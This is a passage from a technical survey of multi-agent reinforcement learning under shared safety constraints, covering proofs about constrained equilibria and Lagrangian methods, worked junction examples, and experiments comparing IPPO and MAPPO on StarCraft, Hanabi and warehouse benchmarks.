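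MACPO was attractive for independent learning because each agent had to check only its own cost. With the correction, each update must account for its effect on every agent's cost, which means ten costs in a team of ten with one constraint each. Someone has to collect those costs and estimate how each agent's actions affect them.

A cruder rule allows simultaneous updates. The single-agent theory also implies that no update can raise a cost by more than

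$$\frac{2 \max_{s,\mathbf{a}} |A_c(s, \mathbf{a})|}{1-\gamma} \sum_{h=1}^n \text{TV}(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h),$$

whichever agents make the changes. If this is no more than the remaining room under the limit, the update is safe. A coordinator could divide the permitted movement among the agents in advance and leave each to use its share as it likes.

If each encounter at the junction is treated as a separate one-step problem, the remaining room is 0.09 and the largest advantage is 0.99, so the robots may change their probabilities of going by a total of about 0.045. If each probability rises from 0.1 to 0.123, both robots go in 1.5% of encounters. They can then measure the remaining room again and take another step, gradually approaching the cap of 0.316 without crossing the limit. The rule requires exact measurements and a known bound on the joint advantage, and the robots can't get either from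 individual cost records.

### A lemma for the team's cost

Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperative team is inherently a team matter, since one collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. They therefore replace own-action costs with a joint cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$ and a single team limit, and adapt Lemma 4.3 to match:

$$J_c(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; J_c(\pi) + L_c(\tilde\pi^i) + \nu \sum_{h=1}^n D(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,\mathbf{a}} |A_c(s, \mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

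The coefficient now uses the joint-action advantage, which corrects part of the original error. But the surrogate $L_c(\tilde\pi^i)$ still combines agent $i$'s new policy with the other agents' old ones. The lemma therefore holds when only agent $i$ changes its policy, but it fails for changes by the whole team, which its statement also covers.

The junction example shows this. In a single encounter ($\gamma = 0$), the margin is zero. Suppose both robots raise their probability of going from 0.1 to 0.9. Robot 1's surrogate is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, so by the lemma the chance that both go is at most $0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09$, but the actual chance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

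With longer horizons, the margin can be large enough to hide the error. The example with the passive agent shows this when Agent 1's cost is the team's cost and the lemma is applied with $i = 1$. When $p$ rises from 0 to 0.1, the lemma's upper bound on the cost increase is about 341, so the actual increase of 4.7 does not contradict it. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the cost increases by 0.0030, but the bound is only 0.0006. The bound therefore fails for a small update of the kind that trust-region methods rely on.

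Aydeniz and colleagues' practical algorithm adds a Lagrange multiplier to MAPPO, along with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations, rather than enforcing the lemma directly. With individual constraints, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its cost advantage from local information. With a team constraint, all agents share one multiplier and one joint cost estimator. Aydeniz and colleagues note that local estimators scale better because their inputs do not grow with the team, but that joint information usually gives better estimates.

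Applying the advantage decomposition to cost repairs the team-cost lemma for sequential updates. Each agent's surrogate then accounts for the agents that have already updated, and the surrogates add up to the correct joint surrogate. *SafeDiSTL* describes a shared-cost form of MACPO in which every agent's update includes the gradient of the shared cost.

At the junction, Robot 1 could raise its probability of going from 0.1 to 0.9 and use 0.08 of the available 0.09. Robot 2's surrogate would then multiply each increase in Robot 2's probability by 0.9 instead of 0.1, because Robot 1 now goes nine times out of ten. Robot 2 could therefore raise its probability only from 0.1 to about 0.111, at which point the chance that both robots go would equal the limit.

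## What is proved about independent learning under a shared safety limit

When two robots share an allowance for collisions, one of them can use up most of it, and then neither can move more often without breaking the limit. Most proofs about learning under a shared limit concern equilibria of this kind, some of which are much worse for the team than others. One proven method lets all the agents learn at the same time, each from its own reward, but they must all see the same cost.

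### Equilibrium within a limit

Suppose all agents share one cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$ and one limit $d$. A product policy $\pi$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium if it is feasible and no agent can raise its own return without breaking the limit:

$$J^i(\pi) \;\ge\; J^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \tilde\pi^i \text{ with } J_c(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \le d.$$

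In a constrained $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by making a permitted change to its own policy. The other agents' policies affect how much an agent gains from a change and, unlike in an ordinary equilibrium, which changes it is permitted to make. Work outside reinforcement learning, such as *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (2024), uses the name generalised Nash equilibrium.

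Suppose each robot at the junction earns 1 for crossing alone and nothing otherwise. If the robots go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their average rewards are $p - pq$ and $q - pq$, so each gains by going more often as long as its partner sometimes waits. Without a limit, both learn to go every time and nobody gets across. With a limit of 0.1 on $pq$, they can raise their probabilities only until $pq = 0.1$, and every pair of probabilities with that product is a constrained equilibrium. Equal caps of 0.316 and having one robot always go are both equilibria, although the second gets a robot across about twice as often.

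### Why a price on cost can fail

This problem remains when agents share a reward. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and both receive the reward shown.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 2 | 4 |

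The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may be at most 1/2.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the agents' probabilities of choosing action 2. A product policy earns $3 - x - y + 3xy$ and has an expected cost of $xy$. For a given cost $k$, the reward is highest when $x + y$ is smallest, which happens at $x = y = \sqrt{k}$. The best reward at that cost is therefore $3 - 2\sqrt{k} + 3k$. It falls from 3 at $k = 0$ to 2.67 at $k = 1/9$, then rises to $4.5 - \sqrt{2} \approx 3.09$ at the limit. (Alatur and colleagues also print this last value as 3, but 3.09 is correct.)

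| Joint policy | Reward | Expected cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plays 2 with probability 1/3 | 2.67 | 0.11 | Constrained equilibrium |
| Both always play 1 | 3 | 0 | Constrained equilibrium |
| One always plays 2, the other half the time | 3 | 0.5 | Constrained equilibrium |
| Each plays 2 with probability 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.5 | Constrained equilibrium and best product policy |
| A shared coin picks (1, 1) or (2, 2) | 3.5 | 0.5 | Best feasible joint policy |
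| Both always play 2 | 4 | 1 | Breaks the limit |

Alatur and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the game's potential function among feasible product policies is a constrained equilibrium. Agents could try to find such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which changes each agent's reward to $r^i - \lambda c$. The game with these rewards still has a potential for any fixed $\lambda$, so independent learners could play it while a separate rule adjusts $\lambda$. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied a multiplier method to teams with common cost limits. Alatur and colleagues note that the approach has worked well in experiments but came without guarantees.

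The method relies on strong duality, which means that the best reward within the limit equals the value of a second problem, the dual. To get the dual value, find the most the agents can earn at each price, with a credit for unused allowance, and then take the price at which this maximum is lowest. In the example, the maximum at price $\lambda$ is

$$\max_{x,\,y}\Big[\,3 - x - y + 3xy + \lambda\big(\tfrac12 - xy\big)\Big] \;=\; \max\Big(3 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\;\; 4 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

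The two terms on the right come from (1, 1) and (2, 2). The expression is linear in each agent's probability, so no randomised product policy can exceed the larger term. The right-hand side is lowest when the Lagrange multiplier is 1, where it equals 3.5. A central controller can earn 3.5 within the limit, so strong duality holds for it. Separate agents can earn only 3.09, which leaves a duality gap of about 0.41 for product policies.

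With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, (1, 1) and (2, 2) each have a penalized reward of 3. Both solve the penalized problem, but (2, 2) has twice the permitted cost. The best product policy has a penalized reward of 2.59, so it does not solve the penalized problem at this penalty or any other.

The reason is clearer on a graph of the best reward at each cost. For a central controller, the graph is a straight line from a reward of 3 at no cost to 4 at a cost of 1, because the controller can use a weighted coin to choose between the two ends. For separate agents, the graph sags between the same ends. Maximising reward minus a fixed penalty per unit of cost amounts to lowering a straight line, whose slope is the penalty, until it touches the graph. If the graph sags, the line can touch it only at the ends.

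If the agents always found the best joint policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, they would play (2, 2) when it is below 1 and (1, 1) when it is above 1, and the multiplier would keep moving back and forth across 1. Once at (2, 2), agents that follow their own gradients stay there until the multiplier passes 2, because neither gains by switching alone before then. The team therefore stays over the safety limit long after (1, 1) has become the better choice. If the agents then adapt quickly compared with the multiplier, they move to (1, 1), which is safe and gives a reward of 3. They stay there because neither gains by leaving, whatever the multiplier.

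### A claim that prices work after all

Feng, Dorothy and Fu, in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, state that strong duality holds under a Slater condition. The condition requires that each agent can bring the team's cost below the limit by some fixed margin, whatever the other agents do. They also give a way to check it, by solving a two-player game for each agent in which that agent tries to lower the cost and the others jointly try to raise it.

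The example above satisfies the condition, because either agent can bring the cost to zero by playing action 1. Strong duality still fails there, so the theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that the set of achievable probability distributions over whole sequences of states and actions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable distributions is also achievable. This is true of correlated policies but not of product policies. For example, two independent agents cannot play (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 1/2 each.

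Feng and colleagues' learning algorithm has a related problem. It repeatedly solves the game with the current Lagrange multiplier on the safety cost, then updates the multiplier. At the end, it draws one of the policies from training at random. If the solver returns the best policy for each multiplier, the algorithm plays (2, 2) about half the time, and its average excess over the safety limit stays near 0.25. This contradicts their bound, under which the drawn policy's average excess shrinks towards zero. Their proof uses a different comparison multiplier at each iteration, in an inequality that is valid only for one fixed multiplier.

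Agents with a common random signal could still use the policies from training. If they drew one together before every encounter, they would in effect toss the shared coin, earning about 3.5 and meeting the limit on average. If they drew only once and kept the result, there would be an even chance of getting a policy that breaks the limit every time. Jordan and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Chen, Ma and Zhou that uses Lagrange multipliers to learn correlated equilibria in general constrained Markov games, where mixing policies is allowed.

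### Taking turns within the limit

Alatur and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for a constrained equilibrium directly. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, starts from a feasible policy and repeats three steps:

1. Each agent works out its best feasible policy, assuming that the others keep theirs.
2. The agents compare how much each would gain.
3. The agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the others stay as they are. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm stops.

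When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent constrained problem, for which strong duality holds and good solvers exist. Only one agent changes its policy at a time, and it first checks the safety limit against its partners' actual policies, so the team stays within the limit after every round.

The potential rises by exactly as much as the updating agent's return, so every round raises it by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$, so the algorithm stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. For two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is 48 rounds. Because each agent's best response is accurate only to within $\varepsilon/2$, the result is a constrained $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

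The proof requires every intermediate policy to be feasible. Alatur and colleagues warn that if the solver returns policies that slightly exceed the limit, the search can get stuck at an infeasible policy that is not an equilibrium.

The search also does not necessarily find a good equilibrium. In the two-action example, suppose both agents start by playing action 2 half the time. If Agent 1 updates first, it raises its probability to 1, which uses up the whole allowance. Playing action 2 more often would also increase Agent 2's reward, but it can no longer do so without exceeding the allowance. The team stops at a reward of 3, although it could have reached 3.09 if Agent 1 had used less of the allowance.

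Agents that don't know how the environment works have to learn from samples. They need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples if they can query a simulator from any state, and on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ if they have to learn by acting and stay within the limit while they do so. Both results cover a single constraint, rely on a margin like the one in the Slater condition, and assume for simplicity that the agents know their own reward and cost functions.

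Alatur and colleagues tested the version with a known environment on a four-by-four grid. Two agents travelled from one corner to a target and incurred a cost of 1 each time they collided on the way, with a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost. They started with a policy under which they never collided and ended with one under which they collided once with probability 0.1. Under one solution of the dual problem, they collided every time.

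### Learning simultaneously within the limit

Having agents take turns updating requires a schedule and a comparison of gains across agents. Jordan and colleagues removed both requirements with iProxCMPG, in which all agents update simultaneously without seeing one another's actions, rewards or policies.

The method splits a hard problem into a series of easier ones. The set of feasible product policies is not convex, so even averaging two safe policies can be unsafe. In the two-action example, $(x, y) = (1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ both have a cost of 0.5, but the halfway point, $(0.75, 0.75)$, has a cost of 0.56. iProxCMPG deals with this by taking proximal steps, which penalise distance from the current joint policy $\pi_t$. Written for rewards instead of the losses that Jordan and colleagues use, the ideal next policy is

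$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \Phi(\pi) - \frac{\lVert \pi - \pi_t \rVert^2}{2\eta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{\lVert \pi - \pi_t \rVert^2}{2\eta} + \beta \le d,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\beta$ a small safety margin. If $\eta$ is small enough, the penalty makes the objective and the constraint well behaved, and the problem has a single solution. The penalty in the constraint also means that the team needs more spare room to make a larger move.

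No agent can solve this problem alone, since it requires the potential $\Phi$ and everyone's policies. The agents therefore approximate the solution with many small steps:

1. All the agents run their current policies for a batch of episodes, and each estimates the team's expected cost from the common cost signal.
2. If the estimate is below the limit, allowing for the margin and a tolerance that shrinks over time, each agent steps in the direction that raises its own return. Otherwise, each steps in the direction that lowers the team's cost.
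3. The penalty pulls each agent part of the way back towards its policy at the start of the proximal step.
4. After a set number of small steps, the agents pick one of the later policies that passed the cost test, at random, and begin the next proximal step from there.

As in learning without a limit, each agent's gradient is its share of the potential's gradient, and the penalty also splits into one part per agent. Because all agents see the same cost, they switch between optimizing reward and cost at the same time, and their separate steps together make one central step on the whole problem.

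In the two-action example, this lets the agents leave the point where turn-taking stops. At $(1, 0.5)$, the reward rises much faster with $y$ than with $x$. As the agents alternate between reward steps and cost steps, $x$ falls and $y$ rises, and they move along the limit towards $(0.707, 0.707)$, the best product policy. At the junction, if the robots start with slightly unequal probabilities, the same process moves them further from equality and towards giving one of them right of way. But the theorem guarantees only a constrained equilibrium. If both agents in the two-action example start with a probability below 1/3, they move to $(1, 1)$ and earn 3.

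### How much experience it takes

With exact gradients, iProxCMPG takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps. When the agents estimate everything from experience, they need about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ proximal steps. Each proximal step takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ small steps, and each small step takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes. The total is about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ episodes, compared with $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for turn-taking with safe exploration. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the experience needed by 128 instead of 32.

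Jordan and colleagues estimate that adding the constraint worsens the rate by a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, whether or not agents take turns. For simultaneous learners, this estimate comes from comparing their result with the $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rate of Ding and colleagues. The factor is $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ if the comparison is with the $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ rate of Mao and colleagues. Whether better methods could narrow the gap is an open question.

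Like some of the results without constraints, the theorem guarantees only that at least one policy reached during training is an approximate equilibrium in expectation. The algorithm returns the last policy, which may not be that one. The theorem also does not guarantee safety during training. The algorithm's small steps respond to the limit only after the estimated cost has exceeded it, so the agents may run unsafe policies while they collect data.

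Jordan and colleagues tested iProxCMPG in two small simulations. The first had two, four or eight factories choosing between clean and dirty production, with a limit on total clean production standing in for a minimum output. In the second, small electricity producers chose how much to sell, subject to a limit on the total. In both, the agents settled close to a constrained equilibrium and roughly met the limit on average. However, each cost was a sum of contributions from individual agents, so the designer could have divided the limit among them in advance. Neither simulation included a cost that depends on a combination of actions, such as a collision.

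### What the agents must share

iProxCMPG is independent in the sense that the agents exchange no messages about what they do or earn. They still need a good deal in common.

| What the agents share | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The full state | Every policy is a function of the state |
| One cost signal and one limit | All agents must switch between reward and cost together |
| A starting policy strictly below the limit | The method improves a safe policy but cannot find one |
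| The same algorithm and settings | The separate steps must add up to one central step |
| A common random index | All agents must continue from the same point in training |

The agents can agree on a seed before training to set the random index. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that running the same algorithm is a form of implicit coordination.

A safe starting policy can be harder to provide. With a single constraint, a central planner can look for a joint policy with the lowest cost. Some deterministic policy always achieves that minimum, and a deterministic joint policy splits into a separate policy for each agent. But the planner has to search a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. With several constraints, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, point out that finding a feasible starting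 point can be NP-hard even for two players. At the junction, a safe starting policy is easy to find because both robots can wait.

The proof also assumes that, from every safe policy, the team can reach one whose cost plus the distance penalty is below the limit by a fixed margin. This rules out safe policies whose cost is just under the limit and rises with every small change to the policy.

### Private costs and private limits

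The theorem does not cover agents that see only their own costs. If Robot 1's private cost is over its limit and Robot 2's is not, Robot 1 takes a step to lower its cost while Robot 2 takes a step to raise its reward. The two steps together no longer make progress on a single problem.

Jordan and colleagues discuss a milder case in which the costs differ but have their own potential function. The agents would still need to know whether the current joint policy meets the limit, and they cannot work this out from their own costs unless they know the potential. If the agents have the same cost but different limits, and can share those limits with each other, they can all adopt the strictest one. The method then works as before, provided some policy meets that limit.

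With private limits, there may be no equilibrium to learn. In the example with the passive agent, if the limit binds only that agent, safe policies exist, but none is an equilibrium because the partner always gains by moving the game to the costly state more often. If the limit binds both agents, the partner has to stop when the passive agent's cost reaches the limit, and that point is an equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour study only shared constraints because an equilibrium may not exist otherwise. An older theorem by Debreu guarantees an equilibrium under private limits if, among other conditions, every agent has a feasible response to whatever the others do, but the passive agent does not always have one.

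Private limits are easier to handle when each depends only on the agent's own behaviour. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (2024) studies decentralised methods for this case and leaves coupled constraints to future work. A robot's battery allowance is an uncoupled constraint if no other agent affects how much power the robot uses, which is not true if it has to brake whenever another robot cuts in front of it.

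### Results that relax the assumptions

Jordan and Kamgarpour also removed the common random index and kept every policy feasible during learning. Each agent adds the same term to its own reward,

$$\kappa \log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small weight. This term, called a log barrier, falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so it pushes the agents back. All the agents also shorten their steps as the remaining room shrinks. The step size takes the number of agents into account, so that even when everyone moves at once, the team uses at most half of the remaining room.

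In the two-action example with $\kappa = 0.01$, agents that start by playing action 2 with probability 0.5 settle at a probability of about 0.703. They receive a reward of 3.08 at a cost of 0.494, slightly inside the limit. With exact gradients, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps, fewer than the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ of iProxCMPG. But the proof covers only games in which the state doesn't change, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy estimates and Markov games to future work. The agents must still start from a feasible policy and observe the shared cost.

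Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, replace the exact potential with an $\alpha$-potential. When one agent changes its policy, the change in this function may differ from the change in that agent's value by up to $\alpha$. Every Markov game has an $\alpha$-potential for some $\alpha$, a result they credit to *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023), although $\alpha$ may be too large to be useful. Their algorithm resembles CA-CMPG. In each round, every agent computes its best feasible response, and only the agent with the largest estimated gain updates its policy.

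An update that helps the agent might now lower the approximate potential, so small gains no longer prove that the search is making progress. The guarantee therefore covers only $\varepsilon > 4\alpha$. The maximum number of rounds is

$$\frac{4n\big(\alpha + \tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\big)}{\varepsilon - 4\alpha}.$$

For two agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 200 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 1,600 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The guarantee no longer holds at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The agents also need a feasible starting policy and a reliable solver for each single-agent problem.

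All these methods limit an expected cost, which still permits occasional accidents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires safety at every state the team visits. A robot moving too fast to stop before an occupied junction has not yet crashed, but no policy can prevent the crash. The algorithm therefore identifies states from which the agents have a way to stay safe indefinitely, and allows only actions that keep the team in those states. From any other state, the agents ignore reward and try to reduce violations, so the starting policy does not have to be safe. The agents update one at a time, and the convergence proof requires a shared reward, a finite number of states and deterministic transitions.

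| Method | Who updates | Type of game | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues | One agent per round | Markov game with a potential | Constrained equilibrium, feasible after every round |
| Jordan and colleagues | All at once | Markov game with a potential | Constrained equilibrium in expectation, possible violations in training |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | All at once | Potential game without changing states | Constrained equilibrium, feasible at every step |
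| Das and Eksin | One agent per round | Markov game with an approximate potential | Constrained equilibrium for $\varepsilon > 4\alpha$, with high probability |
| Li and Azizan | One agent at a time | Deterministic game with a shared reward | Equilibrium with safety at every state |

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Lagrangian game" for agents with cost constraints, such as teams with local limits on energy and time. Any method that uses Lagrange multipliers has to deal with the two-action example, where no multiplier leads separate agents to the best fixed policy within the limit.

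The methods that need the least information do not yet handle safety limits. In Etesami's work, agents learn only from their own states and payoffs, but they have no cost constraint.

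## Experiments that compare independent and centralised training on reward

Proofs about simultaneous learning assume small update steps and accurate estimates. Neural-network agents usually meet neither condition, so only experiments can show how well they learn. Most of these experiments compare IPPO, whose critics take local observations as input, with MAPPO, whose critic takes the whole state. In the best-known comparison, IPPO outperformed MAPPO by a wide margin, but the design of the early MAPPO critic probably accounts for much of the difference.

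### The 2020 StarCraft result

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what lies within a fixed radius, and fights with its teammates against units run by the game's built-in AI. Many maps are named after the two sides, such as 27m_vs_30m, where 27 marines face 30.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 maps at the hardest difficulty level, adjusting its settings slightly between maps. After 10 million steps, IPPO had a median win rate of 80% on the corridor map, where MAPPO had 0%. IPPO had 60% and MAPPO 9% on 6h_vs_8z, and they had 90% and 80% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On these three hard maps, IPPO also beat QMIX, a widely used CTDE method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values through a central network. IPPO and MAPPO both won nearly every battle on two easy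 maps.

The MAPPO scores came from an anonymous September 2020 report by another team. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also ran their own central critic, which performed much worse than local critics on several hard maps. However, they calibrated it using the other team's results, so it was only a partial check.

One suggested reason IPPO avoided the traps found in one-shot coordination games is that a battle breaks one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. IPPO did fall into such a trap in a hunting game that penalises failures to coordinate.

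### What the central critic sees

A later blog post, *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, reran the published code for several versions of both methods. Plain MAPPO, whose critic receives only the global state, won 3% of battles on corridor, close to the 0% reported in 2020. When the critic also received features of the agent it was evaluating, such as its position and last action, the win rate rose to 100%.

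Yu and colleagues used this richer critic in their main experiments. They also searched over as many settings for IPPO and MAPPO as for the competing methods. The table compares win rates (%) from their study and the rerun.

| Map | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO with agent features, Yu and colleagues | IPPO, rerun | MAPPO with state only, rerun | MAPPO with agent features, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
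| corridor | 98 | 100 | 98 | 3 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 88 | 89 | 88 | 26 | 89 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 83 | 84 | 84 | 53 | 85 |
| MMM2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 93 | 90 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 70 | 94 | 75 | 95 | 94 |

The richer critic removes IPPO's lead on the first three maps. On the map with 27 agents, either kind of central critic scores about 20 points higher than local critics.

It is less clear why agent features help. Under a team reward, every agent has the same expected return from a given state, so a critic should not need to distinguish between agents. Another variant in the rerun replaced the features with a fixed random vector for each agent, and it won 100% of battles on corridor and 89% on 5m_vs_6m. The vector identifies the agent but contains nothing about the battle, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. The blog post suggests that having a different value function for each agent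 may encourage varied behaviour, average out errors or help with credit assignment, but it does not test these ideas separately.

Giving a critic more information can also hurt performance. A critic that Yu and colleagues trained on the concatenated observations of all agents did badly, especially on maps with many agents, where this input becomes very long.

### Results beyond StarCraft battles

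Yu and colleagues also tested both methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. During training, the MAPPO critic could receive the agent's own cards as input. With two players, the methods scored about the same, 24.0 for IPPO and 23.9 for MAPPO out of 25. MAPPO led by 0.5 points with three players, 1.1 with four and 2.3 with five. In the five-player game, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8.

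*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison, covering nine methods on 25 tasks. All agents in a task received the same reward. The researchers tuned each method's settings on one task per environment and reused them for that environment's other tasks. The table gives the highest average return that IPPO and MAPPO reached in a selection of tasks.

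| Task | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| Navigation to landmarks (Spread) | −133.9 | −133.5 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.67 | 0.70 |

In the warehouse, robots fetch shelves and see only a three-by-three patch of floor around them. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute MAPPO's lead there to the narrow passages, where four robots can easily block one another. Two robots rarely block each other, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant with two. In Spread, every agent already sees the whole scene, so the central critic provides no extra information.

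The scores of other centralised methods differed from MAPPO's far more than IPPO's did. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, COMA, whose critic judges joint actions, scored 1.2 and QMIX scored 0.3. Rewards are rare in the warehouse, and Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that these methods need more frequent feedback to train their larger networks. QMIX had the best score of the nine methods in Spread, −126.6, and it scored 31.2 in a pursuit task where IPPO and MAPPO both scored about 19. Knowing that a method uses centralised training therefore helps little in predicting how well it will do.

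### When agents must take a risk together

Papoudakis and colleagues also had agents play the Climb Game for 25 rounds at a time. IPPO and MAPPO both earned 175, or 7 per round, although the best joint action would have earned 275. In the penalty game, both found the best outcome when there was no penalty for failing to coordinate. Once the penalty reached 25, both settled on the safe action in every run and earned 50 instead of 250. The theory predicts this because, on average, a converged central critic changes an agent's policy in the same direction as a local one.

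Coordinating the agents' actions during training can help more than centralising the critic. Corrado and Hanna tested a central sampling policy that steers data collection towards joint actions that have been sampled too rarely. They used three tasks that penalise agents if only one of them attempts the cooperative action. In one task, set in a small grid, two agents each receive a reward of 0.9 if they reach a corner together, but lose 0.1 if only one gets there. In the other two, agents must work together to push a boulder or pick up food.

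Over 100 training runs with MAPPO, central sampling raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on the grid, 19 in the boulder task and 10 in foraging. The agents still acted separately when tested. Correcting each agent's sampling separately did not help in the boulder task and lowered the success rate on the grid by 20 points.

Better sampling alone would not produce these gains if the average update moved agents away from cooperation. In most of the original games, cooperation looks like a bad choice at first because a partner acting at random seldom cooperates. Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards in some games so that the average update favoured cooperation from the start, which let them isolate the effect of unlucky samples.

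### Clipping and the size of the team

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether PPO's limit on policy changes explains IPPO's success. IPPO uses clipping to keep both its policy and its critic from changing too much in one update. With both limits removed, it performed poorly on all six maps tested. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped on only some maps, including corridor. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not make up the difference, so clipping does more than slow learning down.

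This test alone does not show that clipping works by reducing non-stationarity, because Schulman and colleagues' robotics results showed that PPO also needs clipping when it trains a single agent.

Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO also benefits from limits on its policy updates. Values of the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ of 0.2 or more often led to worse final policies, while 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final scores. MAPPO also consistently learned worse policies with 15 passes over each batch of experience than with 5 or 10, especially on the corridor and MMM2 maps. Yu and colleagues suspect that fewer passes help because they limit how far the agents' policies move between batches.

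More direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who varied the clipping range $\epsilon$ on StarCraft maps with different numbers of agents. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1, the sum of the agents' policy changes grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Returns at this setting rose steadily and were higher than at larger values of $\epsilon$ on four maps. At 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents.

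Sun and colleagues recommend still smaller clipping ranges, such as 0.03 to 0.08, for the two largest teams. With 5 and 8 agents, a value of 0.01 made the steps too small to learn effectively. The bound in their theorem suggests that the range should shrink in exact proportion to team size. These results support smaller ranges for larger teams but do not establish that exact proportion.

Sun and colleagues compared IPPO and MAPPO on four maps, with clipping set by hand according to team size, and found that the two performed similarly on all four. They infer that controlling policy changes may matter more than the choice of critic.

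They also compared clipping each agent's ratio separately, as is usual, with clipping the ratio for the whole joint action. On the maps with 10 and 27 agents, joint clipping gave better results at the same $\epsilon$, and the difference grew as $\epsilon$ increased.

However, the same $\epsilon$ is much stricter when it applies to the joint ratio, because that ratio is the product of the individual ones. Ten separately clipped agents would each need an $\epsilon$ of just under 0.01 to match joint clipping at 0.1. Joint clipping may have performed better partly because the team's policies changed less with each update. It also requires every agent's action probabilities, which fully independent learners do not have.

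### Shared networks matter more than shared critics

In most of these experiments, the agents share networks. Yu and colleagues also tested MAPPO with separate policy and critic networks for each agent. The table shows the win rates of this version beside those of IPPO with shared networks.

| Map | MAPPO, shared networks | IPPO, shared networks | MAPPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100 | 100 | 99 |
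| corridor | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89 | 88 | 44 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84 | 83 | 38 |
| MMM2 | 91 | 87 | 13 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88 | 84 | 11 |

Replacing the central critic with local critics lowers performance by at most 4 percentage points on these maps, but giving each agent its own network instead of a shared one lowers it by up to 78. On 6h_vs_8z, a shared network learns from the experience of all six agents, while a separate network learns only from its own agent's, so longer training might narrow the gap.

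Papoudakis and colleagues found smaller effects when they averaged over all nine methods. Sharing raised the average return in every environment except the Climb and penalty games, but the differences in average return did not appear statistically significant. Some individual tasks showed clear gains, and the benefit tended to be larger where rewards were rarer.

Agents whose owners cannot pool their data therefore lose the advantage that mattered most in Yu and colleagues' tests.

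### A large gap in a navigation task

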